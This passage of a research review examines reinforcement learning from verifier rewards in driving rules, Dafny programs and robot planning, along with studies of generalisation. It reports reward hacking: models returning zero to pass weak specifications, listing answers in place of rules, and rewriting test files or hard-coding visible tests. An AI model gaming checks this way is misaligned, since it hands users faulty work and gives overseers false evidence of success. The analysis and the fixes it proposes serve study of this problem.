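The parked car satisfies all of the first five rules, which are the only ones in the paper's main text, and twelve of the full fifteen, or 80%. The untrained model's controllers satisfied 60% on average, so by this measure a car that never leaves the junction would count as a large improvement.

Rules 7, 10 and 13 require the car to move, so a parked car can satisfy at most 80% of the fifteen rules. The trained model scored above 90%, so its score can't come from parked cars alone, which is evidence in favour of the training. But the 80% limit holds only in some scenarios, because rules 7 and 10 matter only where a light can turn green, and rule 13 only where there is a stop sign. A parked car would satisfy all fifteen rules in a model of a roundabout alone, which has neither. Yang and colleagues merged their scenario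 models into one, which avoids this problem, but they checked their two worked examples in models of a single junction.

The test in the Carla simulator provides limited support because it covered only rules 1 to 5, and a parked car satisfies all of them. Compliance could rise simply because the cars became more hesitant, and the published comparison does not show how often they completed their manoeuvres.

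None of the fifteen rules refers to the task, either, and rules 7, 10 and 13 accept any movement. The checker would therefore give the same result for a procedure for going straight whether the prompt had asked the model to go straight or turn right.

### Counting rules equally

The ranking that Yang and colleagues use, by number of rules satisfied, can favour a dangerous answer. Suppose the task is to go straight at an ordinary traffic light that keeps changing, and the model gives these two invented answers:

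1. If the light is green, go straight. If it is not green, stop.
2. Stop.

The first answer scores 14 out of 15. It breaks only rule 14, because the car drives on even when a pedestrian is in front of it. The second answer breaks rules 7 and 10, so it scores 13. It can't break rule 13, because there is no stop sign. Training would push the model towards the first answer, in which the car drives into the pedestrian. Adding a better answer that satisfied all fifteen rules would not remove this pair from the data, because the method compares every pair of answers to the same task.

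The count also depends on how many rules cover the same fault. Driving into a pedestrian loses one point, but waiting forever at a green light loses two because rules 7 and 10 overlap. Turning right on red in front of a car from the left, the fault in the untrained model's right-turn procedure, loses three because it breaks rules 5, 9 and 11.

One fix is to compare answers on the most serious rules first and use the count only to break ties. But this alone favours the parked car, which breaks no prohibition. The reward that Xu and colleagues use for robot plans deals with both problems. A plan that breaks a safety constraint scores between −0.6 and −0.4, depending on how close it came to the goal. A safe plan that misses the goal scores between −0.3 and −0.1, and a successful plan scores 1. An unsafe plan therefore can't make up for the violation by getting closer to the goal, and a safe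 plan that does nothing scores far less than a successful one. The scale treats all safety constraints as equally serious, so it would need more levels for a rule book that mixes serious rules with minor ones.

### Tricks in verified programs

The parked car is a hypothetical example, but Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, found real cases of specification gaming in Dafny.

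Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO on programming exercises from the APPS collection, which earlier researchers had translated into Dafny. The training set had 618 tasks and the held-out set had 265. Each task had an English description, a formal specification and an empty method for the model to fill in. A program that passed the verifier earned 1, one that compiled but failed verification earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. A filter gave no reward to programs that changed the specification or switched off the verifier.

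The table shows mean reward in this run and in a later one on filtered tasks.

| Run | Checkpoint | Training reward | Held-out reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Before training | not given | 0.022 |
| First | Step 430 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| First | Step 500 | 0.752 | 0.539 |
| Filtered | Before training | not given | 0.003 |
| Filtered | Step 120 | 0.197 | 0.247 |
| Filtered | Step 150 | 0.090 | 0.097 |

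At step 430, the first run appeared to transfer very well. Held-out reward had risen more than twenty-fold and was only about 0.01 below training reward. By step 500, the gap had widened to 0.21, which Tan interprets as overfitting. A researcher who relied only on this gap would stop training at step 430 and report success.

Tan then read the model's programs for five held-out tasks, logged throughout the training. In one, about packing cowbells into boxes, the specification required only that the result not be negative:

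`ensures result >= 0`

The model's program was `result := 0;`. The verifier accepted it, correctly, because zero is not negative. The program does nothing about cowbells.

In another task, the program had to compute the remaining area of a farm. The specification defined a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, as $ab - a - b + 1$ and required the result to equal the helper's value. The model's program called the helper and returned that value.

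The cowbell program gives wrong answers, so a user who trusted the verifier would have a faulty program. The farm program is correct and arguably what a sensible programmer would write, but it doesn't show whether the model can work out an algorithm, because the specification already contained one.

The programs also became very short and hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next. Tan suggests that the 0.1 reward for compiling encouraged this, because a safe template always earned some reward.

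Partial credit also makes the figures harder to interpret, because a mean reward of 0.581 could reflect a pass rate anywhere from about 53% to 58.1%. The lower figure, $(0.581 - 0.1)/0.9$, assumes that every program that failed the verifier still earned 0.1 for compiling, and the higher figure assumes that none did.

Five tasks out of 265 are enough to show that the model gamed specifications, but not how often. Tan calls the inspection diagnostic and does not estimate the share. The thesis defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs that changed the specification or used a forbidden construct. The cowbell and farm programs did neither, so both would count as strict successes. Checking only for tampering misses programs that exploit a specification that was already weak.

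### Stricter specifications

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 score each task from 0 to 3 on how faithful its specification was to the English description, how much of the solution the specification gave away, and how difficult the task was. This time the tasks came from a full benchmark of 2,334 Dafny tasks, drawn from APPS and other sources. Filtering on these scores left 1,149 tasks, with 919 for training and 230 for testing.

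The filter kept only 29% of the APPS tasks, compared with 58% of the others. This suggests the first run used unusually poor tasks, but the filter also removed tasks for being too easy, so a rejected task did not necessarily have a faulty specification.

On the filtered tasks, the same 7B model's held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. Training reward fell at the same time, so overfitting can't explain the decline. The difference between 0.581 and 0.247 doesn't measure how much of the first result came from gaming, because the filtered run also had harder tasks, new sources and a different output format. Testing the model from the first run on the filtered tasks would have shown this more clearly.

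Tan's explanation for the poor result is that honest reward was too rare. If each of $K$ answers to a prompt passes with probability $p$, the group contains both passes and failures, which GRPO needs, with probability

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

When the model gives eight answers to a task, the chance that they include both passes and failures is 99% if it passes half the time and 15% if it passes 2% of the time. A task whose specification accepts zero as an answer soon produces this mixture, while a hard task with a sound specification rarely does. Early in training, the model therefore learns most from the tasks that are easiest to game.

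A third run used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and allowed up to four attempts per task. After a failed attempt, the model received its last program and the verifier's error messages. A pass on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt reduced the reward by a quarter. The penalty for changing the specification or bypassing the verifier was now 0.5. The share of held-out tasks that the model solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 32.5% at the best checkpoint and 31.1% at the end.

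The thesis abstract describes this as an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the two figures measure different things. The 9.7% is the 7B model's mean reward for a single attempt, at the end of the run that had declined. Because the reward includes partial credit, the model's actual pass rate could have been anything up to 9.7%. The 31.1% is the share of tasks that the 30B model solved in up to four attempts. Tan acknowledges in the text that the comparison is between whole systems. The comparable figures are 5.4% and 31.1%, which use the same model and measure.

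The model became better at writing Dafny on the first try but learned very little about repairing a program from error messages, which the set-up was meant to teach. Of 320 logged attempts at held-out tasks, each with up to four tries, 90 ended in a verified program, 87 on the first try and only three after a failure. A single pass rate over four tries would have hidden this difference. On training tasks, more than half of the episodes that began with a failure later collapsed into empty or nearly empty programs.

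The third run is still the best evidence in the thesis that training on a verifier's results carries over to new tasks, because the filter had removed many of the weak specifications. The run doesn't show how many of the verified programs matched the English description.

### How a trick spreads from task to task

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied how tricks spread in a setting small enough to calculate exactly. A tiny network answered 64 multiplication problems, and a deliberately faulty checker accepted one wrong answer to each problem along with the right one. They kept the number of faults constant and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

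Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong. Training reduced this rate to 2.5% when each problem had a different wrong answer, but the rate ended at 16% when all 64 problems had the same one.

The reason is that all the problems share the network's parameters. When the checker accepts "42" on one problem, the model becomes a little more likely to answer "42" on every problem, and when the checker rejects it, the model becomes less likely to. If a trick works on only a few problems, training on the others makes it less likely overall. When Li and colleagues gave each problem separate parameters, it no longer mattered whether the problems shared wrong answers.

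The 16% is an average over ten runs that ended between 2% and 56%, half of them below the starting level. With larger training steps, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. All 64 problems were also in the training set, so the experiment shows how tasks reinforce each other's mistakes during training, but not whether those mistakes carry over to new tasks. Still, it gives a reason to worry most about tricks that work on nearly every task, such as stopping the car or returning zero.

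In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found such a trick in a task closer to formal specification. The model sees descriptions of several trains, some heading east and some west, and has to write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual checker tests only whether the rule gives the right direction for each train shown. A model can satisfy it by listing the answers, such as "train 0 is eastbound" and "train 3 is eastbound".

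Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with the usual checker and one with a stricter checker. The stricter checker applied the model's rule to a copy of the task in which every train and car had a new name, so a genuine rule would still work but a list of names would fail. From about the middle of training, the model with the usual checker increasingly listed answers instead of giving a rule, while the model with the stricter checker hardly ever did. Since the two runs differed only in the checker, the weak check must have caused the behaviour. Listing works on every task of this type, so it would have looked like excellent generalisation on a held-out test with the usual checker.

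They also tested models from several companies. GPT-5-mini listed answers on no tasks at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The GPT-4 models never listed answers. These comparisons are weaker evidence about training, because the models differ in many other ways, and all the tasks come from one benchmark about trains.

### From an arithmetic puzzle to ordinary programming

A trick might also reappear on tasks where the original loophole doesn't exist. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models on one puzzle and examining their behaviour on ordinary programming exercises.

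In the puzzle, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another with the test, and it can edit both, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that anything passes. The training reward depends only on whether the test passes, but a separate calculation shows whether the answer is right.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained the models by SFT on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, including the fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) that had passed by cheating. They then trained the models with GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat from GRPO alone, cheated on 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated after the same training.

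They then tested three of the models on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The models could see up to three tests for each exercise, but not the rest. Another model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether a solution had gamed the visible tests, for example by storing the expected outputs. Its agreement with human judges was between 0.60 and 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Before training | After SFT and GRPO |
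|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

The figures are the share of gamed solutions among those that passed the visible tests. For the third model, Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after SFT and 17% after GRPO. The pattern was similar on a harder set of LeetCode exercises, but the rates were lower.

The trained Qwen2.5-7B model cheated on the puzzle by rewriting the test file, while on the HumanEval exercises the models wrote solutions that worked only for the visible tests. Because the technique changed, Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a general disposition to exploit the reward.

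Part of the rise may also come from how the percentages are calculated, since they leave out solutions that failed the visible tests. Suppose a model passes 97 exercises honestly and games 3, which gives a rate of 3%. If training damages its programming ability so that it passes only 5 honestly and still games 3, the rate rises to 38%, although it games no more often than before. Khalifa and colleagues had a good reason to leave out failed solutions, since a model that fails everything should not count as honest. But honest performance on the puzzle did deteriorate as cheating increased, so the number of gamed solutions among all attempts would be a useful second figure.

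A further experiment supports their interpretation. They reduced the reward for cheating on the puzzle, leaving the rest of the training unchanged. Larger reductions led to less gaming on HumanEval, where the rate fell from 38% to 15%, so a penalty on the puzzle alone changed behaviour on other tasks. Removing the cheating examples before SFT worked even better on the puzzle itself, where cheating stayed close to zero and the model solved about 78%, the best result of any condition.

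Some gaming may come from the original model rather than from training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study, compared training on weak and strengthened test suites. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the trained model's wrong programs were probably ones the original model already produced. Gaming on a new task therefore doesn't prove that training taught it, and a study needs to measure the rate of gaming both before and after training.

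### Goal conditions and trivial passes

The simplest protection against the parked car is a rule that requires the task itself. PDDL problems have one built in, because a plan must reach the goal as well as obey the constraints, so an empty plan normally fails. The driving rules have none, although sample code in the appendix of Yang and colleagues' paper includes a suitable candidate, a rule that the car must keep turning left eventually. As it stands, this rule is too strict, because a careful driver would break it if the arrow never turned green. A fairer version is

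$$\Box\Diamond\,\text{green arrow} \rightarrow \Box\Diamond\,\text{turn left}$$

which requires repeated left turns only if the arrow repeatedly turns green. Goal conditions have the same weakness as any other rule, however. The cowbell task had one, and it accepted zero.

A second protection is to look for rules that an output satisfies trivially. Rule 3 forbids going straight unless the light is green. To see whether the light made any difference, one can check the same controller against the stronger rule "never go straight". If it passes that too, its pass on rule 3 is trivial and should not count as evidence that the model learned the rule. Checking only that the light was red at some point isn't enough, because the parked car also meets red lights. A trivial pass is not always a fault, since a controller that correctly turns right also never goes straight.

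Running a few deliberately useless outputs through the checker before training also helps. Testing a parked car, an empty plan or a program that returns zero takes almost no effort. The cowbell task would have failed this test immediately, though the farm task would have passed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) automates the search by fuzzing, which means generating many inputs for a checker to find ones it wrongly accepts. Neither method finds tricks outside the range of outputs it tries.

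When there are too many faults to fix them all, Li and colleagues' experiment suggests starting with the wrong answers that the model already gives on many tasks. In their toy setting, two repairs that removed the same number of faults led to final accuracies up to 38 points apart.

People or language models can also review the specifications, as Claude did for Tan. A reviewer can catch both the cowbell and the farm task by comparing the specification with the English description. Review by a model is cheap, but the model can misread a specification. Dantas and colleagues found that most machine translations into PDDL had the wrong meaning, which shows how easily such errors survive. The scores therefore need checking against human judgements on a sample. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) instead proposes reviewing a sample of the model's responses and using the verdicts to correct the training.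 This requires someone who can tell whether a response is right, and automatic checking was supposed to save that labour.

### Constraints that change the plan

SLoSa, the robot-planning system of Xu and colleagues, filters out constraints that make no difference. For each problem, a classical planner first finds a plan without any safety constraint. The researchers then add a constraint and have a planner solve the problem again. They keep the problem only if the verifier gives these three results:

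1. The original plan solves the original problem.
2. The original plan breaks the new constraint.
3. The new plan solves the problem and satisfies the constraint.

If the original plan tightens nut 2 before nut 1, the filter keeps a problem that requires nut 1 to come first but removes one that requires nut 2 to come first, because the original plan already satisfies that requirement. A model that ignored the constraint and reproduced the original plan would therefore fail every problem the filter keeps.

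The table gives percentages for 200 test prompts. The two commercial models had no special training and received only the problem and instructions.

| Model | Training | Success | Impossible action | Broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | SFT | 59.0 | 36.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | SFT and GRPO | 70.5 | 25.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-8B | SFT | 62.0 | 30.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-8B | SFT and GRPO | 74.0 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
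| Qwen3-14B | SFT | 67.0 | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | SFT and GRPO | 76.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 26.5 | 73.0 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | none | 31.0 | 55.5 | 0.0 |

The trained models succeeded far more often than the much larger commercial ones, mainly because they had learned to write legal plans in these four domains, meaning plans without a format error or an impossible action. Better compliance with constraints was not the reason. A fair comparison of compliance again covers only legal plans. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 54 of them, and one broke a constraint. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 69, and none did. The fully trained Qwen3-4B wrote 145, and one did.

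The effect of the filter itself is clearest when the same model is trained on different data. Besides the two versions in the first section, Xu and colleagues trained another on problems that each had a constraint, and half of these constraints changed the plan.

| SFT data for Qwen3-4B | Success | 95% interval | Unsafe plans among those that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 3.5% | 1.7–7.0 | 80.0% |
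| Half of the constraints change the plan | 53.0% | 46.1–59.8 | 5.4% |
| All constraints change the plan | 59.0% | 52.1–65.6 | 0.8% |

Most of the benefit came from including constraints at all. Going from half to all raised success by six points, but the two intervals overlap. Unsafe plans fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, which is a drop from about six plans to one. The filter probably helps, but a larger test is needed to confirm it.

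The filter may be more valuable as a way of choosing test problems. If many constraints in a test make no difference, a model can score highly without using them. Fan and colleagues reported 95.5% for Qwen3-14B in the same four domains, against 76.0% on the filtered test set here. The two test sets also differ in other ways, so the filter may not have caused the drop, but only the lower score comes with some assurance that the constraints mattered.

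That assurance applies only to the one original plan. Most problems have several solutions, and if the planner had happened to tighten nut 1 first, the filter would have discarded the rule about nut 1. A model that tends to produce different plans from the planner's may satisfy a constraint by luck.

The filter also doesn't test whether a constraint is worth obeying. In one of Xu and colleagues' household examples, a robot has to put salmon in the refrigerator, and the constraint requires it to open the refrigerator before picking up the salmon. In another, it must put a laptop on the table before putting a clock there. Both constraints change the plan, so both pass the filter, but the order of the laptop and the clock has no obvious connection with safety.

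## Whether wider training, a different training signal or a larger model changes the result

Belcamino and colleagues' model solved most new problems in its ten training domains and none in two other domains. Training on checked outputs may only ever teach a separate method for each domain, in which case other studies should find the same failure. The failure may instead be specific to this experiment. Ten domains may be too few, a model with 1.7 billion parameters may be too small, and plans from a classical planner contain no reasoning that a model could reuse in other domains. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary each of these conditions, though mostly with puzzles, mathematics and code rather than formal planning.

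### More training environments

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, tested the effect of wider training most directly. They wrote 400 training environments by hand. Each environment combines a program that generates problems of one kind with a checker for the answers, so it is closer to a domain than to a single task. In one environment the model must sort a list, in another it must complete a Sudoku grid, and in a third it must find a function with a given derivative.

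In one study, researchers set aside 50 environments at random and generated 50 test problems from each. From the remaining environments they built training sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each containing all the smaller sets. They then trained four models on each set under the same conditions, three with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. All four did better on the held-out environments when trained on more environments.

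The amount of data can't explain this, because a single environment already generates unlimited problems. The result also makes model size alone a less likely explanation for the planning failure, since three of these models were slightly smaller than Belcamino and colleagues' model. However, those three had already been trained extensively in reasoning.

Zeng and colleagues publish the results as curves without values, so readers can't calculate a transfer ratio. Larger training sets may help partly because they contain near-copies of the test environments, as IFTrain does for IFBench. Among the 400 environments, for example, two concern Hamiltonian paths, which are routes that visit every point of a network once, and two are versions of the number puzzle Countdown. If one environment in a pair is held out, the other has a 4% chance (16/399) of being in a randomly chosen training set of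 16 environments and a 64% chance (256/399) of being in one of 256. Removing all environments similar to the held-out ones from training would show how much of the gain remains.

Training on many environments also worked better when the difficulty matched the model's ability. The system makes an environment harder once the model solves 90% of that environment's hardest current problems. This avoids groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, which give GRPO no training signal. When Zeng and colleagues trained models on the same 256 environments with a fixed range of difficulty, the models did worse, even though that range included every level the adjustable version had reached.

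Training one of the 1.5B models on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU hours raised its average score on six outside benchmarks in mathematics, code and logic by 3.37 points. Continuing the model's original training for 3,600 GPU hours added only 0.49 points. Training on artificial puzzles therefore carried over to ordinary benchmarks, but the gain was small.

### Transfer between kinds of puzzle

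In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) tested transfer from one category of puzzle to another, but did not vary the number of environments. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO. Accuracy on a held-out task from the same category as the training tasks rose by between 2.0 points (cognition) and 11.7 points (algebra). The table shows some results, in percent, for categories absent from training.

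| Test category | Before | After training on other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 (algorithms), 45.6 (games) |
| Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 (algorithms), 6.8 (games) |
| Cognition | 11.6 | 24.9 (logic), 24.7 (games) |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 (algebra), 7.6 (logic) |
| ARC (visual patterns) | 6.5 | 4.2 (algebra), 4.3 (games) |

These gains may not come from the general ability that was missing in the planning study, although they look like it. Training on games raised the model's algebra score by 21.8 points, even though the model made little progress on games themselves. A skill it barely acquired seems unlikely to help that much. The model may instead have learned something that every category needs, such as giving the answer in a form the checker can read. The scores leave out the separate reward for formatting, but an answer still gets no credit if the checker can't find it.

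Gains were smaller on outside benchmarks. After training on the mathematical categories, Qwen gained 9.7 points on MATH and a Llama model of the same size gained 1.1. Each model gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, which is less than the standard error.

### Whether the curve levels off

Three studies from 2026 increased the number of training environments for agents, which are models that use tools or edit files over many steps. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four sets of tool-use tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. The gains shrank after 500 environments but continued.

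*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns from adding environments, for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its evidence is that going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step adds 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would be smaller even if every environment helped equally.

The largest of the three, *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), tested whether models could build a complete software project from a description. The success rate rose from 23.8% without the new environments to 36.5% with 3,000 and 46.4% with 5,577. By these figures, the improvement was nearly linear, with no sign yet of levelling off. The gain per thousand environments fell slightly after 3,000, from 4.2 to 3.8 points, although the paper describes the gains as more pronounced after that point.

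These curves don't all measure the same kind of breadth. In the software study, each new environment is another code project, so the test is closer to a new task in a familiar domain. The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that this distinction is essential because more tasks under one set of rules cannot prepare an agent for different rules. Zeng and colleagues' experiment supports this argument, since their models needed more kinds of problem, not just more problems. None of these studies varies the number of PDDL domains, so it is unknown whether a planner trained on 200 domains would solve any problems in Rover.

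### Rule changes in a card game and a navigation task

Belcamino and colleagues also replaced most of their SFT with verifier rewards, which made no difference in the new domains. The best-known evidence that the training signal does matter is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025).

One task is a card game in which the model has to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. The prompt includes the values of the jack, queen and king, which are all 10 during training but 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Another is a navigation task in which the model follows directions through city streets. It trains with compass directions such as "north" and is tested with relative ones such as "left". Each task has a text version and a version with images.

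Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT so that it could produce readable answers. They then continued training from that checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the percentage of card problems solved and of navigation steps taken correctly under the new rules.

| Task | Shared starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
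|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The gains from reinforcement learning are modest, especially on the cards, though the title suggests that it taught the model to generalise. SFT caused a much larger change. The starting model could already follow relative directions in text at 80.8% of steps, and it lost that ability after SFT.

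The gains from reinforcement learning also depended on the number of rounds of checking and the amount of SFT beforehand. The model received the checker's feedback and could try again. On the text version of the card game, ten rounds of checking raised performance under the new rule by 5.99 points, while a single round raised it by only 0.48. Reinforcement learning failed without any SFT, and it couldn't restore performance under the new rule when it started from a checkpoint with too much SFT.

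### Why the two methods might differ

Reinforcement learning tends to change the model less than SFT does, because it trains on the model's own outputs instead of a fixed set of examples. It is therefore more likely to preserve abilities that the training task doesn't use.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this explanation. They trained a 3B language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. At the same level of success on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost less of their earlier ability. The loss followed the distance between the old model $\pi_0$ and the new model $\pi$ on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

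$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The distance between the old and new models is zero when their probabilities match for every output, and it grows as the new model gives less probability to outputs that were likely under the old one. A curve based on this distance explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

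Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on outputs from a model trained by reinforcement learning preserved old abilities as well as reinforcement learning itself did. The outputs used for training therefore seem to matter more than the training formula. The study used tasks outside the training only to measure forgetting, not whether gains carried over, but its finding fits Chu and colleagues' navigation result, which was mainly a loss of performance. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) similarly found that, after training on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning also improved performance on other kinds of task, while SFT often lowered it on tasks that don't need reasoning.

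### Varied prompts and written reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute the collapse to the training prompts. If every prompt states that a king counts as 10, the model can get every training example right without using that sentence. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' planning model trained on plans without constraints and then ignored the constraints in the test.

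To check this explanation, Lin and colleagues trained models to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, using the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When they changed the prompt to require numbers instead, success fell to zero. They then kept the new prompt but made the checker accept only the old words. The Qwen model's success returned to 93%, so it could still play but kept using the old words despite the new instructions.

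They then tried two remedies. One was to vary the command names and card values between prompts, and the other was to train on written reasoning as well as answers. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in percent.

| Training | Sokoban, trained commands | Sokoban, numbers | Cards, trained values | Cards, 11–12–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 61 | 6 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 78 | 7 |
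| SFT, written reasoning | 100 | 80 | 95 | 86 |
| SFT, both | 100 | 98 | 96 | 89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 93 | 80 |

Varying the training prompts solved the Sokoban problem but hardly helped with the card rule that Chu and colleagues had used. These prompts never gave a face card a value above 10, so the new rule also required unfamiliar arithmetic. Written reasoning did help with the card rule, even when the training prompts never changed. Unchanging prompts therefore explain only part of the original result.

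This comparison favours SFT more than it appears to. The written reasoning came from another model that had already been trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. Their reinforcement learning baseline was also sometimes poor. The Llama version solved only 43% of Sokoban problems with the trained commands, so it had not learned the task well enough to test what carries over.

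### Equal amounts of data and training

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out another imbalance in typical comparisons, where SFT gets one correct answer per problem while reinforcement learning samples eight answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve general reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT with one answer per problem scored below 43.8.

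Hou and colleagues then gave SFT as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, and most of the difference disappeared. When they also added about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the total number from reinforcement learning, the two methods performed roughly equally. They suggest that wrong answers can still contain useful steps. Adding wrong answers is awkward when training on specifications, because a model that copies failed outputs also copies their violations.

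SFT did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of its training data came from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% came from a larger model. Producing most of that data requires running reinforcement learning first, so the result doesn't show that SFT can replace reinforcement learning. It does show that SFT can train a model to do what another model learned through reinforcement learning.

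The general reasoning average also depends partly on answer format. One of the twelve tasks, MMLU-Pro, usually offers ten choices, so random guessing would score about 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2%, and the model trained with SFT on the larger model's answers scored 1.1%. A score that far below chance suggests that answers often could not be extracted for scoring. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 45.7%, and this gain accounts for about 3 of the 10 points it added to the average.

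The length of training also matters. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. Performance on some other kinds of task fell after one pass through the data, but after eight passes it had recovered and usually exceeded the starting level. The number of passes mattered more than the number of examples. With the same number of training steps, models scored 59.9% on a science test after seeing 2,500 examples eight times, compared with 46.8% after seeing 20,000 examples once.

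The results for program-checked instructions are less encouraging. Qwen3-14B's IFEval score rose from 64.2% to 68.9%, but it reached 71.7% without the long reasoning in the training data. Training on solutions to an arithmetic puzzle improved the model's science and coding scores but lowered its IFEval score to 61.3%, so better reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model better at following constraints. Training on the long reasoning also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

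A fair comparison of the two signals therefore has to give both methods:

- the same starting checkpoint
- the same prompts, with equally varied rules
- the same number of outputs, and similar amounts of computation
- outputs that either all contain reasoning or all leave it out
- the same way of choosing a checkpoint, without using the test results.

A comparison of SFT with another training method also has to state where the SFT examples came from. If both methods train on outputs from the same trained model, the comparison tests whether the training formula matters. An engineer who must choose a method before having such a model needs a comparison that also counts the cost of producing the examples.

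Studies of planning and Dafny usually compare a model after SFT with the same model after further training with verifier rewards. Yan and colleagues measured their improvement on composed programs this way. Without a third model that gets an equal amount of extra SFT, the comparison can't show whether the gain came from the verifier's reward or just from more training.

### Success on the first attempt and after many

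Training with verifier rewards can only reinforce successful outputs the model already produces, so the starting model's ability limits what this training can add.

Researchers measure that ability by giving the model many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, called pass@$k$, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

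In a hypothetical example, a model solves problem A in 2% of attempts and problem B in 1%. With 256 attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving A at least once and a 92% chance of solving B. Training then raises A to 60% and lowers B to zero. Average success on the first attempt rises from 1.5% to 30%, but average success within 256 attempts falls from 96% to 50%. The model is now much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve B.

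*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern in several families of models. The trained models' reasoning already appeared in the original models' outputs, and the trained models could not solve some problems that the original models could solve with enough attempts. Wei and colleagues found a similar loss when they allowed 32 attempts at instruction-following prompts.

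This pattern doesn't always hold. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gave models guidance on problems at or beyond the limit of their ability before reinforcement learning. Success rose both on the first attempt and within 256 attempts for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. More varied training may help too. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments with training on 25,000 real programming problems. Training on the artificial problems led to higher coding success within ten attempts and better results in mathematics, but the sets also differed in source and type of problem.

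Pass@$k$ can overstate ability when answers are easy to guess. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 23% chance of finding it within 256 attempts. Pass@$k$ suits formal plans better, because a random sequence of actions will almost never reach the goal.

This suggests extending the planning study by giving the untrained model 256 attempts at each Rover and Briefcase problem. If it solved some, training would have suppressed an existing ability, but if it solved none, the model probably had no planning skill in those domains for training to strengthen.

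### Larger models

Larger models usually gain more from the same training, but the pattern is irregular. After Ren and colleagues' mathematics training, Qwen3-14B gained 17.6 points on a coding test and 19.2 on the science test, while Qwen3-8B gained only 1.9 and 8.8. Even smaller models gained little or got worse, and tended to write longer answers without reasoning better. *EnvScaler* (2026) also found that supervised fine-tuning reliably helped all its models, while the benefit of reinforcement learning depended more on the model, and small models struggled in new environments.

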